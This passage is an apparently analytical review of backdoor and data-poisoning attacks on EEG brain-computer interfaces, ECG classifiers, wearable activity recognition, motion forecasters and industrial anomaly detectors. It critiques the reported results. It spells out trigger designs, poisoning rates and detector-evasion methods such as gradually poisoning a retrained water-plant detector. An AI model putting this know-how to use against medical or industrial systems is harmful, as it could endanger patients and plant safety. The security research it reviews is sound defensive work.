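The success rates before poisoning look too low. A two-class model with 63% accuracy should misclassify roughly a third of the other class's recordings as the target class, with or without pulses. Meng and colleagues probably counted only recordings that the classifier got right until they added the pulses. This would not change the conclusion, because the rise after poisoning is so large.

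Pulse height strongly affected the results. The largest pulses were 30% of the signal's standard deviation on the error data, 150% on imagined movement and 1% on the picture data. Meng and colleagues suggest that different hardware and tasks explain the spread. They also report that poisoned recordings look normal, which is harder to believe of pulses 1.5 standard deviations high. With the faintest pulses on the picture data, the attack on EEGNet succeeded only 5.8% of the time, yet the network's clean accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.3%. The network presumably couldn't detect the pulses, so the poisoned recordings had the same effect as ordinary mislabeled data.

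The attacker can use fewer poisoned recordings than the table shows. Against EEGNet, poisoning 6% of the data gave an average attack success rate of about 60% on the error and movement tasks, and poisoning 1% gave about 80% on the picture task.

### Fewer electrodes

EEG software often subtracts the average of all electrodes from each one, which removes any signal they share. If the attacker adds identical pulses to every electrode, this step deletes them. If the attacker adds pulses of height a to a fraction p of the electrodes, those electrodes keep pulses of height (1 − p)a, and the others gain inverted pulses of height pa. Pulses added to 30% of the electrodes therefore keep 70% of their height.

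Meng and colleagues therefore tried adding pulses to randomly chosen electrodes, which often worked better than using all of them. On the imagined-movement data, which has 15 channels, pulses on 10% of the electrodes (one or two) succeeded on 92.6% of recordings with EEGNet, compared with 82.0% when all electrodes were used. DeepCNN showed the same pattern on that data, but on the picture data its success rate fell from 98.7% with all electrodes to 90.8%, 72.6% and 57.3% as the share dropped to 30%, 20% and 10%.

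In the 2023 journal version, Meng and colleagues found that the averaging step and two other common cleaning methods had little effect on the attack in most cases. They also gave each class its own waveform, such as a pulse train for "left hand" and a sawtooth for "right hand", so the attacker could choose which class the model predicted.

The 2023 paper suggests creating the pulses with electromagnetic interference near the electrodes but leaves this to future work, so all the success rates come from pulses added in software.

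### A filter as the trigger

Members of the same group later replaced the added waveform with a filter. In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), the attacker changes a recording X, with one row per electrode and one column per time step, into

X′ = W · X

The filter W is a table of weights that replaces each electrode's reading with a weighted mix of all the electrodes' readings at the same moment. The attacker filters a small share of the training recordings, gives them the target label, and later applies the same filter to set off the backdoor. The mixing is the same at every time step, so the attacker doesn't need to start the trigger at a particular point in the recording. The filter also cannot introduce a frequency that none of the electrodes recorded.

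The attack worked on three datasets from different types of BCI. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* describes the filter as universal and adversarial, meaning that the attacker computes a single filter that misleads a classifier on any recording. The attacker needs a model to test the filter on while computing it, so one who can't see the victim's classifier would need a surrogate. The attacker would also need access to the signal-processing software, because outside interference is unlikely to mix the electrode signals in exactly the right proportions.

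### Professor X

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Professor X*, made triggers out of real brain recordings, which lets the attacker leave every label in the training data correct. The attack has three steps:

1. Pick one real recording from each class to serve as that class's trigger.
2. Choose which electrodes and frequencies to alter for each trigger.
3. At those electrodes and frequencies, blend the strength of each wave in the recording under attack, A_x, with its strength in the trigger, A_t, and leave everything else alone.

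The blend is

A′ = (1 − α) · A_x + α · A_t

with α set to 0.8, so the altered waves get most of their strength from the trigger. The attack changes half of the electrodes and a tenth of the frequencies, and it keeps the timing of each wave within its cycle. During poisoning, the attacker blends a "happy" trigger only into recordings with the label "happy". Someone who checked the labels would find nothing wrong, but the classifier would still learn that this particular mix of frequencies means "happy". Later the attacker can blend it into any recording.

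With 62 electrodes there are about 4.65 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose half of them, so Liu and colleagues search by reinforcement learning. A small network proposes electrodes and frequencies, the attacker trains a backdoored classifier with them, and the network's reward increases with clean accuracy and attack success. The reward also favours high frequencies, which look like noise, and frequencies spread over several bands. Against EEGNet, random choices still succeeded on 72% to 86% of inputs, compared with 86% to 100% for learned choices.

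The spreading protects the trigger from filters. Without it, removing frequencies above 30 hertz cut the attack's success rate on imagined movement from 100% to 25%, the chance level, but with it the rate stayed at 100%.

The next table gives averages over three networks, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results. They tried every class as the target for each recording, including its true class, so a trigger with no effect would score exactly the chance rate. For comparison, they extended the two earlier attacks to several targets by giving each class its own pulse height or learned filter.

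| Task | Chance | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, Professor X | Success rate, Professor X | Success rate, pulses | Success rate, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, 3 classes | 33.3% | 49.3% | 52.9% | 88.1% | 73.3% | 37.9% |
| Imagined movement, 4 classes | 25.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% | 98.9% | 72.9% | 25.4% |
| Phase of an epileptic seizure, 4 classes | 25.0% | 47.1% | 46.3% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 26.4% |

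Professor X did best overall, though plain pulses came close on the seizure data and beat it there on one network. The filters' failure is weak evidence against the 2024 filter attack, which used one target class and, according to Liu and colleagues, let the attacker control the victim's training. In their comparison, the attacker had to compute the filters on a local model trained only on the poisoning set.

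A bigger problem is that on imagined movement, the classifiers were barely better than guessing even without an attack. Preserving their accuracy therefore shows little about whether the attack would preserve the accuracy of a classifier that works. Liu and colleagues also did not apply their triggers to cleanly trained classifiers. A trigger that carries the frequencies of a real "happy" recording might push a cleanly trained emotion classifier towards "happy" by itself, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success comes from the backdoor.

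The poisoning rate is also unclear. The same EEGNet results appear once with a rate of 40% and once with 10%. Both rates are hard to reconcile with the emotion data experiment, where the attacker poisons the recordings of one of the 15 people, or about 8% of the training data.

Work on EEG triggers has continued. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Spatialspectral-Backdoor*, also designed their attack around the characteristics of EEG signals.

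### A cosine wave in a heart recording

The heartbeat datasets in TSBA's tests were small and contained single beats. *SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a setup closer to a screening tool. Its data were 8,528 single-lead recordings from a 2017 PhysioNet competition, lasting from 9 seconds to more than a minute. Its classifier, a 13-layer convolutional network that had won the competition, sorts each recording into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers), another rhythm, or noise.

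The trigger was a short cosine wave of fixed amplitude, and the target label was atrial fibrillation, so a successful attack produces a false alarm. When the trigger covered 2% of the recording, poisoning 1% of the training data gave a success rate of 0%. Poisoning 5% raised the success rate to 97.67%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.08% to 83.05%. With a trigger covering 5% of the recording and 10% poisoning, the attack worked almost every time.

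In a 30-second recording, 2% is 0.6 seconds, which is less than one heartbeat at rest. If the percentages apply to the whole dataset, the attack has no effect with about 85 poisoned recordings and almost always succeeds with about 430. The 0% result also serves as a control, since it means that the wave alone does not make the classifier predict atrial fibrillation. An exact zero is still odd, because a classifier with 85% accuracy should mistake a few recordings for atrial fibrillation anyway.

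Chang and colleagues then tested federated learning, in which hospitals keep their patients' data and send only model updates to a central server for averaging. They simulated 100 hospitals, 20 of which took part in each of 100 rounds. The attacker controlled some of the hospitals and poisoned part of the data at each one. The table gives the success rates.

| Hospitals under the attacker's control | 10% of their data poisoned | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
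|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.8% | 42.3% | 60.3% |
| 30% | 24.2% | 33.9% | 65.4% |
| 50% | 17.0% | 47.9% | 71.0% |

Poisoning more data at each hospital helped the attacker much more than controlling more hospitals. When the attacker controlled half of the hospitals and poisoned 10% of their data, about 5% of all the data was poisoned, and the attack succeeded only 17% of the time. The same share of poisoned data gave a 97.67% success rate in ordinary training. Averaging with honest updates probably dilutes the backdoor. The federated model was also less accurate, with a clean accuracy of 70.2% before any attack, so it may have learned the trigger less well too.

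Chang and colleagues call the drop in clean accuracy modest. It ranged from zero to about ten points and did not track the amount of poisoning, so random variation between runs seems to be large.

They also attacked models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die, using 17 measurements from the first 48 hours. The trigger was a small random change to the measurements that can vary during a stay, such as blood pressure but not height. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack worked on 94.05% of patients when the model was a logistic regression.

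### Backdoors inherited from a pretrained model

A hospital with few labelled recordings might download a model trained on a large dataset and adapt it. Wang and colleagues studied what happens if someone has tampered with the downloaded model. Users often keep a model's early layers unchanged and retrain only the last ones, which receive only what the early layers output. If the trigger makes the early layers produce the same output as they would for a normal heartbeat, the adapted model will classify the beat as normal, however the user retrains the later layers.

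The attacker doesn't need the original training data. They rank the network's neurons and choose ones that matter for the output and are unlikely to change much in later retraining. They then search for a short waveform that strongly activates those neurons. Defenders can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, to remove unfamiliar patterns, so the attacker also checks during the search that an autoencoder can reproduce the waveform. The attacker then retrains a few layers on artificial inputs reconstructed from the model itself.

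Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on two ECG classifiers. The first, with a clean accuracy of 90.8%, gave the target label to 91.3% of triggered beats from the original model's data and 98.4% of those from an "external" set. The second had a clean accuracy of 78.2%, and the attack succeeded on 94.7% and 99.8% of triggered beats, respectively. Poisoning lowered accuracy by at most about 3%. When a defender pruned or fine-tuned the model, the attack still had a success rate of 93.3%, compared with 38.2% for a version not designed to withstand these defenses.

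The external ECG set was the remaining fifth of the same data, so the results give little evidence about whether the backdoor would still work with another hospital's patients and equipment. The attack also depends on the user leaving the early layers unchanged.

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* describes backdoors in publicly shared EEG models as a growing risk that nobody has yet addressed. One such model is LaBraM, a large pretrained model of brain signals.

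### What could go wrong for a patient

The most serious outcomes are a missed arrhythmia or seizure, a false diagnosis, and a wrong command to a device. Meng and colleagues mention wheelchairs, exoskeletons, and spellers for people who have no other way to communicate. Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker driving a patient's wheelchair down a staircase, or causing a normal state to be reported throughout a seizure. In each case the attacker needs access at two different times.

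| Attack | Access before the model is in use | Access when the trigger is needed | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses | a few training recordings | the software, or possibly interference near the electrodes | wrong command or letter |
| Filter | a few training recordings, and possibly control of training | the signal-processing software | wrong command |
| Professor X | training recordings, with correct labels | software that holds the complete window | missed seizure |
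| Cosine wave | training recordings | the stored or incoming ECG | false diagnosis |
| Inherited backdoor | a pretrained model that others download | the patient's ECG | missed arrhythmia |

An attacker with access to only the training data could cause these harms only by accident, if the trigger resembles something that occurs naturally. Meng and colleagues chose pulses as the trigger partly because they look like common interference, so a faulty device near a poisoned BCI might activate the backdoor with no attacker present. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen.

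An attacker with physical access may be the patient. Chang and colleagues point out that patients increasingly send in their own measurements, and that some have reasons to falsify them, such as hiding a stigmatised condition or moving up a surgical waiting list. Clinicians could attack a model to profit from unnecessary treatment. An outsider might put malware on the system that stores the recordings, which would require no physical access. Ono and colleagues' low success rates in hardware suggest that physical injection into an ECG is harder.

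A false alarm is probably easier to catch than a missed event. If a model reports atrial fibrillation, a doctor may check the trace before starting treatment and find no irregular rhythm. A recording that the model labels normal may never reach a doctor. However, hiding an event takes more work. Professor X's classifier labels one-second windows, so an attacker would have to alter about 60 in a row to hide a one-minute seizure. Altering a wheelchair command would take less time, but the user would notice the error, and a BCI in real use would usually have been calibrated on that user's own recordings. In Meng and colleagues' 2023 tests, such calibration raised accuracy and weakened the backdoor without removing it.

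None of these studies reports a backdoored EEG or ECG model outside research. Chang and colleagues, who reviewed 101 papers on attacks and defences in healthcare AI, say that this research relies mainly on controlled experiments with public data, because medical records are private and testing live systems raises ethical problems. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that there are none, since a hospital that saw one wrong diagnosis would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

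## Wearable activity recognition

Smartwatches and phones contain motion sensors, and activity-recognition models use their readings to infer what the wearer is doing. People control their movements more easily than their heartbeat or brain waves, so in principle a wearer could set off a backdoor with a gesture. Researchers have barely tested this. Most published attacks on motion data add the trigger in software, and some may not involve a backdoor.

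### From movement to a label

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, including the effect of gravity, and a gyroscope measures rotation about the same axes. Software filters the readings and cuts them into windows, often with each window overlapping half of the previous one. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) uses windows of 128 readings at 50 readings per second, or 2.56 seconds. A classifier then labels each window, using either summary statistics, such as each channel's average and spread, or the raw readings. Walking produces a regular rhythm in the readings. Standing and lying both produce steady readings, but gravity acts along different axes of the sensor. A fall produces a short, violent spike, usually followed by stillness.

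People move differently, so a model trained on some of them can do badly on others. Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained a network on half of the people in UCI HAR, a dataset of 30 volunteers who did six activities with a phone at the waist. Its accuracy was 81.5% on windows from that half and 61.4% on windows from the other half. On a dataset recorded during people's daily routines, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 25.3%. Part of the drop is probably ordinary overfitting, since the higher figures seem to include training data.

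The sensor's position matters even more. A network trained on a chest sensor classified 98.8% of chest recordings correctly but only 12.2% of ankle recordings, which is close to chance for 11 activities.

A sensor can also turn on the body. If a watch slips around the wrist by an angle θ, two of its axes mix:

a′_x = a_x · cos θ + a_y · sin θ

a′_y = a_y · cos θ − a_x · sin θ

If the trigger is a jerk of 2 m/s² along x and gravity adds 9.8 m/s² along y, then after the watch slips by 30 degrees, the jerk adds only 1.7 m/s² to x while gravity adds 4.9, so the loose strap changes the x channel more than the trigger does. This affects triggers made by physical movement, but an attacker who alters the readings in software can write to the x channel whichever way the watch faces. The total acceleration, √(a_x² + a_y² + a_z²), stays the same when the watch turns, so a movement with a distinctive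 total acceleration should make a more reliable trigger than one that depends on direction.

### A new trigger for every window

Chathoth and Lee's attack, which alters a smartwatch's readings on their way to a cloud service, computes a separate change for each window. Their generator is built like an autoencoder, but it outputs a trigger δ instead of rebuilding the window x. Training minimises

L = ℓ(C(x + δ), y_t) + λ‖δ‖²

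C is the service's classifier, y_t is the target label and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the trigger small.

Chathoth and Lee assume that the attacker can submit windows and see only the returned labels. Their training procedure doesn't fit this assumption well. Improving the generator requires knowing how a slight change in δ would change the loss, but a slight change usually leaves the label the same. An attacker could avoid this problem by training a surrogate model on the returned labels, but the procedure doesn't include one, so the experiments probably used the classifier's internals.

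The table gives the success rates for one target label. The last column is for a generator trained on data the classifier had not seen, equal in size to a tenth of the dataset.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Random noise | Generator | Average change to a reading | Generator, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait, 118 people | whether two walking recordings come from the same person | 7% | 91% | 12% | 54% |
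| MotionSense, 24 people | which of six activities | 20% | 98% | 17% | 95% |
| UCI HAR, 30 people | which of six activities | 67% | 97% | 26% | 96% |

On UCI HAR, adding random noise was enough to make the model classify two thirds of the windows as the target class, so a high success rate on that dataset is less impressive. But the noise was more than five times as large as the generator's changes. The gait model was the hardest to attack without its training data, which Chathoth and Lee attribute to how much walking varies between people.

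Chathoth and Lee also tested three defences. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of triggered inputs in the classifier's internal activations, found none. Pruning half of the weights left the attack's success rate on UCI HAR at 98% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 92.9% at worst. They conclude that these defences are largely ineffective, but the classifier had learned only from clean data, so it had no backdoor to find or remove.

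The third defence retrained the gait classifier on triggered windows, after which it classified 94.1% of them correctly. Attacks from a newly trained generator still succeeded 87% of the time. An attacker with a real backdoor could not recover so easily, because they would have to get a new trigger into the training data.

Other attacks do put backdoors in motion models. FreqBack worked on at least 91% of inputs from gestures, racket sports and epilepsy-related movements, though with half of the training data poisoned. A cruder trigger did much worse in *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that use a phone's touch and motion readings to check that the person holding it is the owner. The trigger set four channels to a constant high value for the last five of 50 time steps.

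The backdoored models accepted 25% to 48% of triggered recordings, depending on the task and network. They also accepted 23% to 40% of impostors who used no trigger. The trigger never raised the acceptance rate by more than 10 points, and it lowered the rate for people browsing a photo gallery. These results suggest that the poisoning mostly made the models worse at telling people apart, although Lahrech and colleagues call backdoors a systemic risk to this kind of authentication.

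### Poisoned recordings from a diffusion model

Motion data is scarce, so developers sometimes add synthetic recordings to their training sets. Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026) attack this step in *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*. Their attack uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from recordings a little at a time and can then turn noise into new recordings. It also uses a variant of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption. The variant scores how well motion data fits a written description, and the attack uses this score at each denoising step to steer the data towards the description.

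A developer could use a text-guided diffusion model to generate recordings of older people, who may rarely use wearable devices. The attacker instead gives the model a false description, for example by pairing a walking recording with the text "An old man is running". The altered recordings make up 10% of the activity classifier's training data. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker runs the wearer's data through the same diffusion model before it reaches the classifier.

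Briston and colleagues tested this on recordings of car assembly work, everyday activities and hand gestures. The classifier learned from a few examples of each activity, normally ten. On the assembly data, the success rate rose from 60% with five examples to 90% with 20, and it also rose with more examples on the other two datasets. The F1 score, which combines how many windows of each activity the classifier finds and how often it is right about them, fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on the assembly data, from 0.933 to 0.873 on everyday activities and from 0.949 to 0.901 on gestures. Briston and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a careful developer might notice a drop of 0.06.

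The experiments by Briston and colleagues are weak evidence for a new kind of backdoor. They don't compare the attack with a simpler trigger or test the altered recordings on the clean classifier. If the diffusion model turns a walking recording into one that looks like running, a clean classifier would also label it running. Briston and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy, but they don't measure how much it changes the recordings.

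Briston and colleagues expected the attack to work better when the text description guided more of the denoising steps, but it worked better with fewer, which they attribute to noise left in the data. This suggests that the trigger may be the leftover noise rather than the text. If so, an attacker could probably do without the diffusion model.

The datasets are also small, with gestures from two people and everyday activities from four, so the tests provide little evidence of how the attack would work on a new wearer. According to the conclusion, success rates exceed 80% with less than 10% poisoning, but all the reported experiments use 10%.

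### BadHMP: a false forecast of the body

Some models predict how a person will move in the next second, so that a robot can work beside them or an exoskeleton can move with them. *BadHMP* (Xu, Wang and Chang, 2024) puts a backdoor in two such forecasters. The data are the three-dimensional positions of 22 or 25 joints, recorded by motion capture rather than worn accelerometers. Each model reads 50 frames, or two seconds, and predicts the next 25.

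The trigger is a movement of the left arm, which the attacker copies from a real recording onto another person's body. They first rescale the source recording so that its bones are as long as the other person's. Let x be the original position of a joint, s its position in the rescaled source recording, and x̃ its altered position, where j is the joint and n the frame. In the 50 input frames, the attacker changes only the arm:

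x̃_{j,n} = x_{shoulder,n} + (s_{j,n} − s_{shoulder,n})

The arm now moves as in the source recording, but from the other person's shoulder. In the 25 future frames, every joint follows the source recording, starting from where it was in the last input frame:

x̃_{j,n} = x̃_{j,50} + (s_{j,n} − s_{j,50})

A footballer whose left arm makes the chosen movement would then appear to walk. The attacker poisons 10% of the training recordings and doesn't need to know which forecaster the victim will train. The table gives the average error per joint, in millimetres, for one forecaster on Human3.6M, a large motion-capture dataset.

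| Time ahead | Clean error, clean model | Clean error, backdoored model | Triggered error, clean model | Triggered error, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 12.4 | 12.1 | 37.1 | 3.1 |
| 400 ms | 62.4 | 62.2 | 121.1 | 4.8 |
| 560 ms | 81.9 | 83.0 | 166.7 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 ms | 118.3 | 121.1 | 168.5 | 7.1 |

This evidence is stronger than that for most of the forecasting attacks. Xu and colleagues also gave the triggered inputs to a clean model, which the tests of BackTime and BadTime didn't do, so the fall from 168.5 to 7.1 is due to the poisoning. The other forecaster and a second dataset gave similar results. With only 2% of the recordings poisoned, the triggered error at one second was still 13.8 on Human3.6M, but 46.2 with the other forecaster on the second dataset.

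The backdoored model predicts the false future far more accurately than it predicts real movement. The false future is easier to predict because all the poisoned recordings in the Human3.6M test share one source recording, so the model only has to memorise one second of movement and attach it to the person's last pose.

Xu and colleagues also checked that the poisoned recordings look natural. The largest acceleration was 43.7 in the poisoned recordings and 44.1 in the clean ones, and bone lengths varied by almost the same amount. These checks wouldn't catch an arm that passes through the chest or a seated person whose joints start moving as if walking. Retraining the model on 30% of the clean data raised the error on triggered inputs at one second from 7.1 to 21.7, still far below a clean model's 168.5.

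### A movement as the trigger

BadHMP's trigger is a movement that a person could make, but in the experiments no one performed it. The researchers copied the same 50 frames into every recording, always aligned with the start of the window. A real attacker would make the movement slightly differently each time, with another arm and at an uncertain moment in the window. The forecaster might still respond, especially if the attacker poisoned the data with several versions of the movement, but this is untested.

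In the closest physical test, *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that recognises hand movements from reflected radar signals. Their trigger is a piece of metal about the size of a phone, which the attacker can wear under clothing. The attacker adds a few poisoned recordings to the training set, then later wears the metal so that the model classifies a push as a pull. Bi and colleagues simulated the reflections to find the best place on the body for the metal, and report high success rates on a working radar system. An accelerometer, though, wouldn't detect the metal unless it changed how the person moved.

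The case for movement triggers in wearables is mostly theoretical. A gesture passes through the sensor, the filter and any encryption as ordinary data, so the attacker needs no access to the device. Poisoning could also be easy, since a contributor could make the gesture while recording and submit a false label without editing any file. In Burbano and colleagues' attack on cruise control, another car's driving rhythm set off the backdoor, which shows that a movement the sensors measure correctly can work as a trigger.

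A trigger gesture must be rare enough that people don't make it by accident, but simple enough to produce similar sensor readings on different bodies and when the strap has turned. Three quick flicks of the wrist might work if people don't make the same motion during everyday tasks such as cooking. Because the wearer has to make the gesture, this trigger suits people who want to fool their own device and is much less useful against an unwilling victim.

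### Mislabelled data without a trigger

Label flipping needs no gesture, because the attacker only changes training labels. In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022) assume that a company collects labelled recordings from the phones of volunteers, some of whom are attackers. They gave random wrong labels to part of UCI HAR and trained several models. They then tried to repair the labels by replacing each one with the most common label among the nine most similar recordings in a small trusted set. The table shows accuracy for two of the models.

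| Labels flipped | Neural network | Random forest | Neural network, repaired | Random forest, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94% | 92% | | |
| 5% | 77% | 84% | 93% | 92% |
| 15% | 39% | 56% | 91% | 89% |
| 30% | 19% | 27% | 89% | 88% |

The losses are hard to explain. With 30% of the labels flipped at random among six activities, the correct label is still by far the most common for each kind of movement, so a random forest should still be fairly accurate. Khan and Abusager's random forest lost less than one point of accuracy when 20% of its labels were wrong. Something else in the experiment may have made these models worse.

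Even if the true losses are smaller, a developer with trusted test data is more likely to notice them than to notice a backdoor. The repair might also weaken some backdoors. A walking window with a faint trigger still resembles other walking windows, so the repair would probably restore its correct label, and the model would then learn to ignore the trigger.

### What could go wrong for the wearer

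Shahid and colleagues give the example of a device that calls for help after a fall, and an attacker who trains it to classify a fall caused by a heart attack as sitting down. A backdoor is poorly suited to this attack because falls are unpredictable and the person falling won't make a special gesture first. The attacker would need software on the device or the server that constantly adds the trigger, and that software could simply block the alert instead. Consistently mislabelling falls in the training data would require no access after training, but Shahid and colleagues tested only random label flips. A backdoor is more likely to cause harm by accident, if something common, such as a loose strap, happens to resemble the trigger.

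In rehabilitation, a patient who finds the exercises painful could use a gesture to make the device record them as done, and a therapist who trusts the log might then make the programme harder too soon. BadHMP is more worrying where a machine acts on the forecast. Xu and colleagues mention exoskeletons, prosthetic limbs and robots that work beside people. Such a robot could hit a person's arm if the forecast put the arm 17 centimetres from its true position. Xu and colleagues tested only the forecasts, and a robot that also measures the person's current position might be able to correct the error.

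In exercise tracking, the wearer is again the most likely attacker, perhaps to earn a reward from an insurer or an employer. The harm is mostly financial, and there are easier ways to cheat, such as using sound to add false steps, as Trippel and colleagues did. Gait authentication is a more serious target, because an attacker could unlock someone else's account if the model accepted the attacker's walk as the owner's.

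## Anomaly detectors in industrial monitoring

A triggered backdoor in an anomaly detector can be harder to notice than one in an activity classifier. The classifier gives a wrong label, which the wearer may notice, but the detector raises no alarm, as a healthy detector would in a plant that is running well. Researchers have put backdoors in detectors for one model water network, with mixed results. They have studied poisoning without a trigger more closely, because operators keep retraining these detectors on data that an attacker may be able to influence.

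### How a detector raises an alarm

In a water plant or factory, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves. They report to a central system, which supplies the anomaly detector with data. *Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) explains that plant equipment can stay in service for up to 30 years and often lacks the computing power to run cryptography. A detector is easier to add than cryptography because it only has to read the data.

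Some detectors learn from examples of attacks, but recordings of attacks on working plants are scarce, so many learn only from normal operation. These detectors either predict the next readings or rebuild the current ones with an autoencoder. They have learned only normal relationships, such as how fast a tank fills when a pump is on, so they usually predict or rebuild abnormal states badly.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, use this rule:

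r_k = max_i |ŷ_{k,i} − y_{k,i}|

alarm if min(r_{t−W}, …, r_t) > τ

Here y_{k,i} is the value of sensor i at time step k, and ŷ_{k,i} is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The error r_k is the largest mismatch across the sensors at step k. The detector raises an alarm only if every error in a short window exceeds the threshold τ, so a single odd reading doesn't trigger it.

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.2 monitors a tank whose readings all range from 0 to 1. Pump A fills the tank and pump B empties it, and in normal operation they never run together. Pump A is now running although the tank is almost full. An attacker has trained the detector with a backdoor whose trigger is a report that both pumps are on.

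| Detector | Reported level, A, B | Rebuilt level, A, B | Largest error | Alarm if it persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no trigger | 0.95, 1, 0 | 0.62, 0.98, 0.03 | 0.33 | yes |
| Clean, trigger | 0.95, 1, 1 | 0.55, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.70 | yes |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.95, 1, 0 | 0.65, 0.97, 0.04 | 0.30 | yes |
| Backdoored, trigger | 0.95, 1, 1 | 0.86, 0.96, 0.93 | 0.09 | no |

The trigger raises a clean detector's anomaly score, because the combination of pumps was not in its training data. The backdoored detector has learned to reconstruct that combination accurately, along with any other readings that appear with it. The reported level is still 0.95, so an operator watching the screen could see the danger that the detector misses.

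### Three ways to blind it

An attacker can evade a detector without tampering with its training by falsifying the data it reads during the attack. In Erba and Tippenhauer's tests, simply replacing sensor readings with constants reduced recall (the share of attack readings that a detector flags) to as low as zero. PASAD, one of the detectors they reviewed, handles each sensor separately, so it can't detect inconsistencies between sensors.

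Gradual poisoning works through retraining. The attacker reports slightly false readings that the detector accepts as normal, and the version retrained on them accepts somewhat larger deviations. The attacker repeats this until the detector classifies the real attack as normal operation.

A backdoor is meant to suppress the detector's alarms only when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (2024) studies detectors that learn only from normal sequences, and adds the requirement that the poisoned training data look almost unchanged.

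| Method | What the attacker alters beforehand | What the attacker alters during the attack | What the detector should still catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | nothing | the data the detector reads | any attack that the attacker doesn't disguise |
| Gradual poisoning | readings used for retraining | the readings that the planned attack falsifies | attacks unlike the planned one |
| Backdoor | training data or the model | the part of the data that holds the trigger | any attack without the trigger |

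Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) argue in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that a backdoor is easier for the attacker than gradual poisoning or evasion. Gradual poisoning requires knowing in advance which readings the attack will produce, and learning this takes either a trial run, which the detector would catch, or an accurate simulator of the plant. Evasion may require heavy computation during the attack. The argument is good against gradual poisoning but weaker against evasion, because evading the detector with a constant value takes no computation.

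### Shifting what counts as normal

Retraining is hard to avoid because the data drift over time. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two recordings made at different times in the same test plant, where the drift was large enough to make a detector trained on the older one useless. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai first tested how far an attacker could exploit this retraining, and they returned to the question with Biggio in the 2021 paper. NIST's warning about poisoned industrial detectors refers to this kind of attack.

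Both studies assume the attacker controls one sensor and fully knows the detector. The controller and the detector receive the same false readings. Operators retrain only on data that raised no alarm, so every poisoned sequence must look normal to the detector.

The simpler of the two methods, interpolation, starts from a normal sequence and moves part of the way towards the planned attack. If the result would raise an alarm, the method takes a smaller step. Otherwise, it retrains the detector on the result and continues from there. The other method, back-gradient optimisation, runs the training backwards to work out how each change in a poisoned sequence would alter the detector's weights. A poisoned sequence has to cover at least one full cycle of a periodic signal to keep to the signal's normal behaviour. It also has to be much longer than the stretch that the planned attack falsifies,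 because each false value affects all the overlapping windows that contain it.

The data came from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant in Singapore. Its sensors and actuators produce 51 readings per second, and the dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. The researchers used only the recorded data, not the plant itself.

In the first study, Kravchik and Shabtai got only four of ten attacks past the detector, and only after shrinking those four to between a third and 70% of their original size. One of them needed no poisoning because the smaller attack was already below the detection threshold. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of the four, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the other. The two researchers conclude that an autoencoder trained on physical data is hard to manipulate.

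The second study used seven attacks on tank-level sensors and reached a less comforting result. The table shows how many the researchers could hide.

| Readings per window | Interpolation | Back-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Successful poisoning took between one and 39 sequences. The most likely cause of the difference between the studies is how the researchers represented the attacks. The first study used the recorded attack values, which often lay far outside the normal range. One reached 1.8 on a scale where normal operation never exceeded 1. The dataset lacks the true water levels during attacks, so for the second study the researchers applied similar changes to normal recordings, and no change exceeded the width of the normal range. The retraining procedure also differed, and neither study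 separates its effect from that of the attack representation. Adding sensors can't explain the difference, because the second detector also read three or four related signals.

The detector's resistance depends on the attack and the settings. Longer windows make poisoning harder, and on SWaT they lowered the average F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831. Kravchik and colleagues could lower the threshold to 0.05 on this dataset without false alarms. They also ran a short-window and a long-window detector side by side on artificial signals. For the largest attack they tried, the interpolation method needed eight poisoned sequences against the short-window detector alone, five against the long-window detector alone, and 62 against both together.

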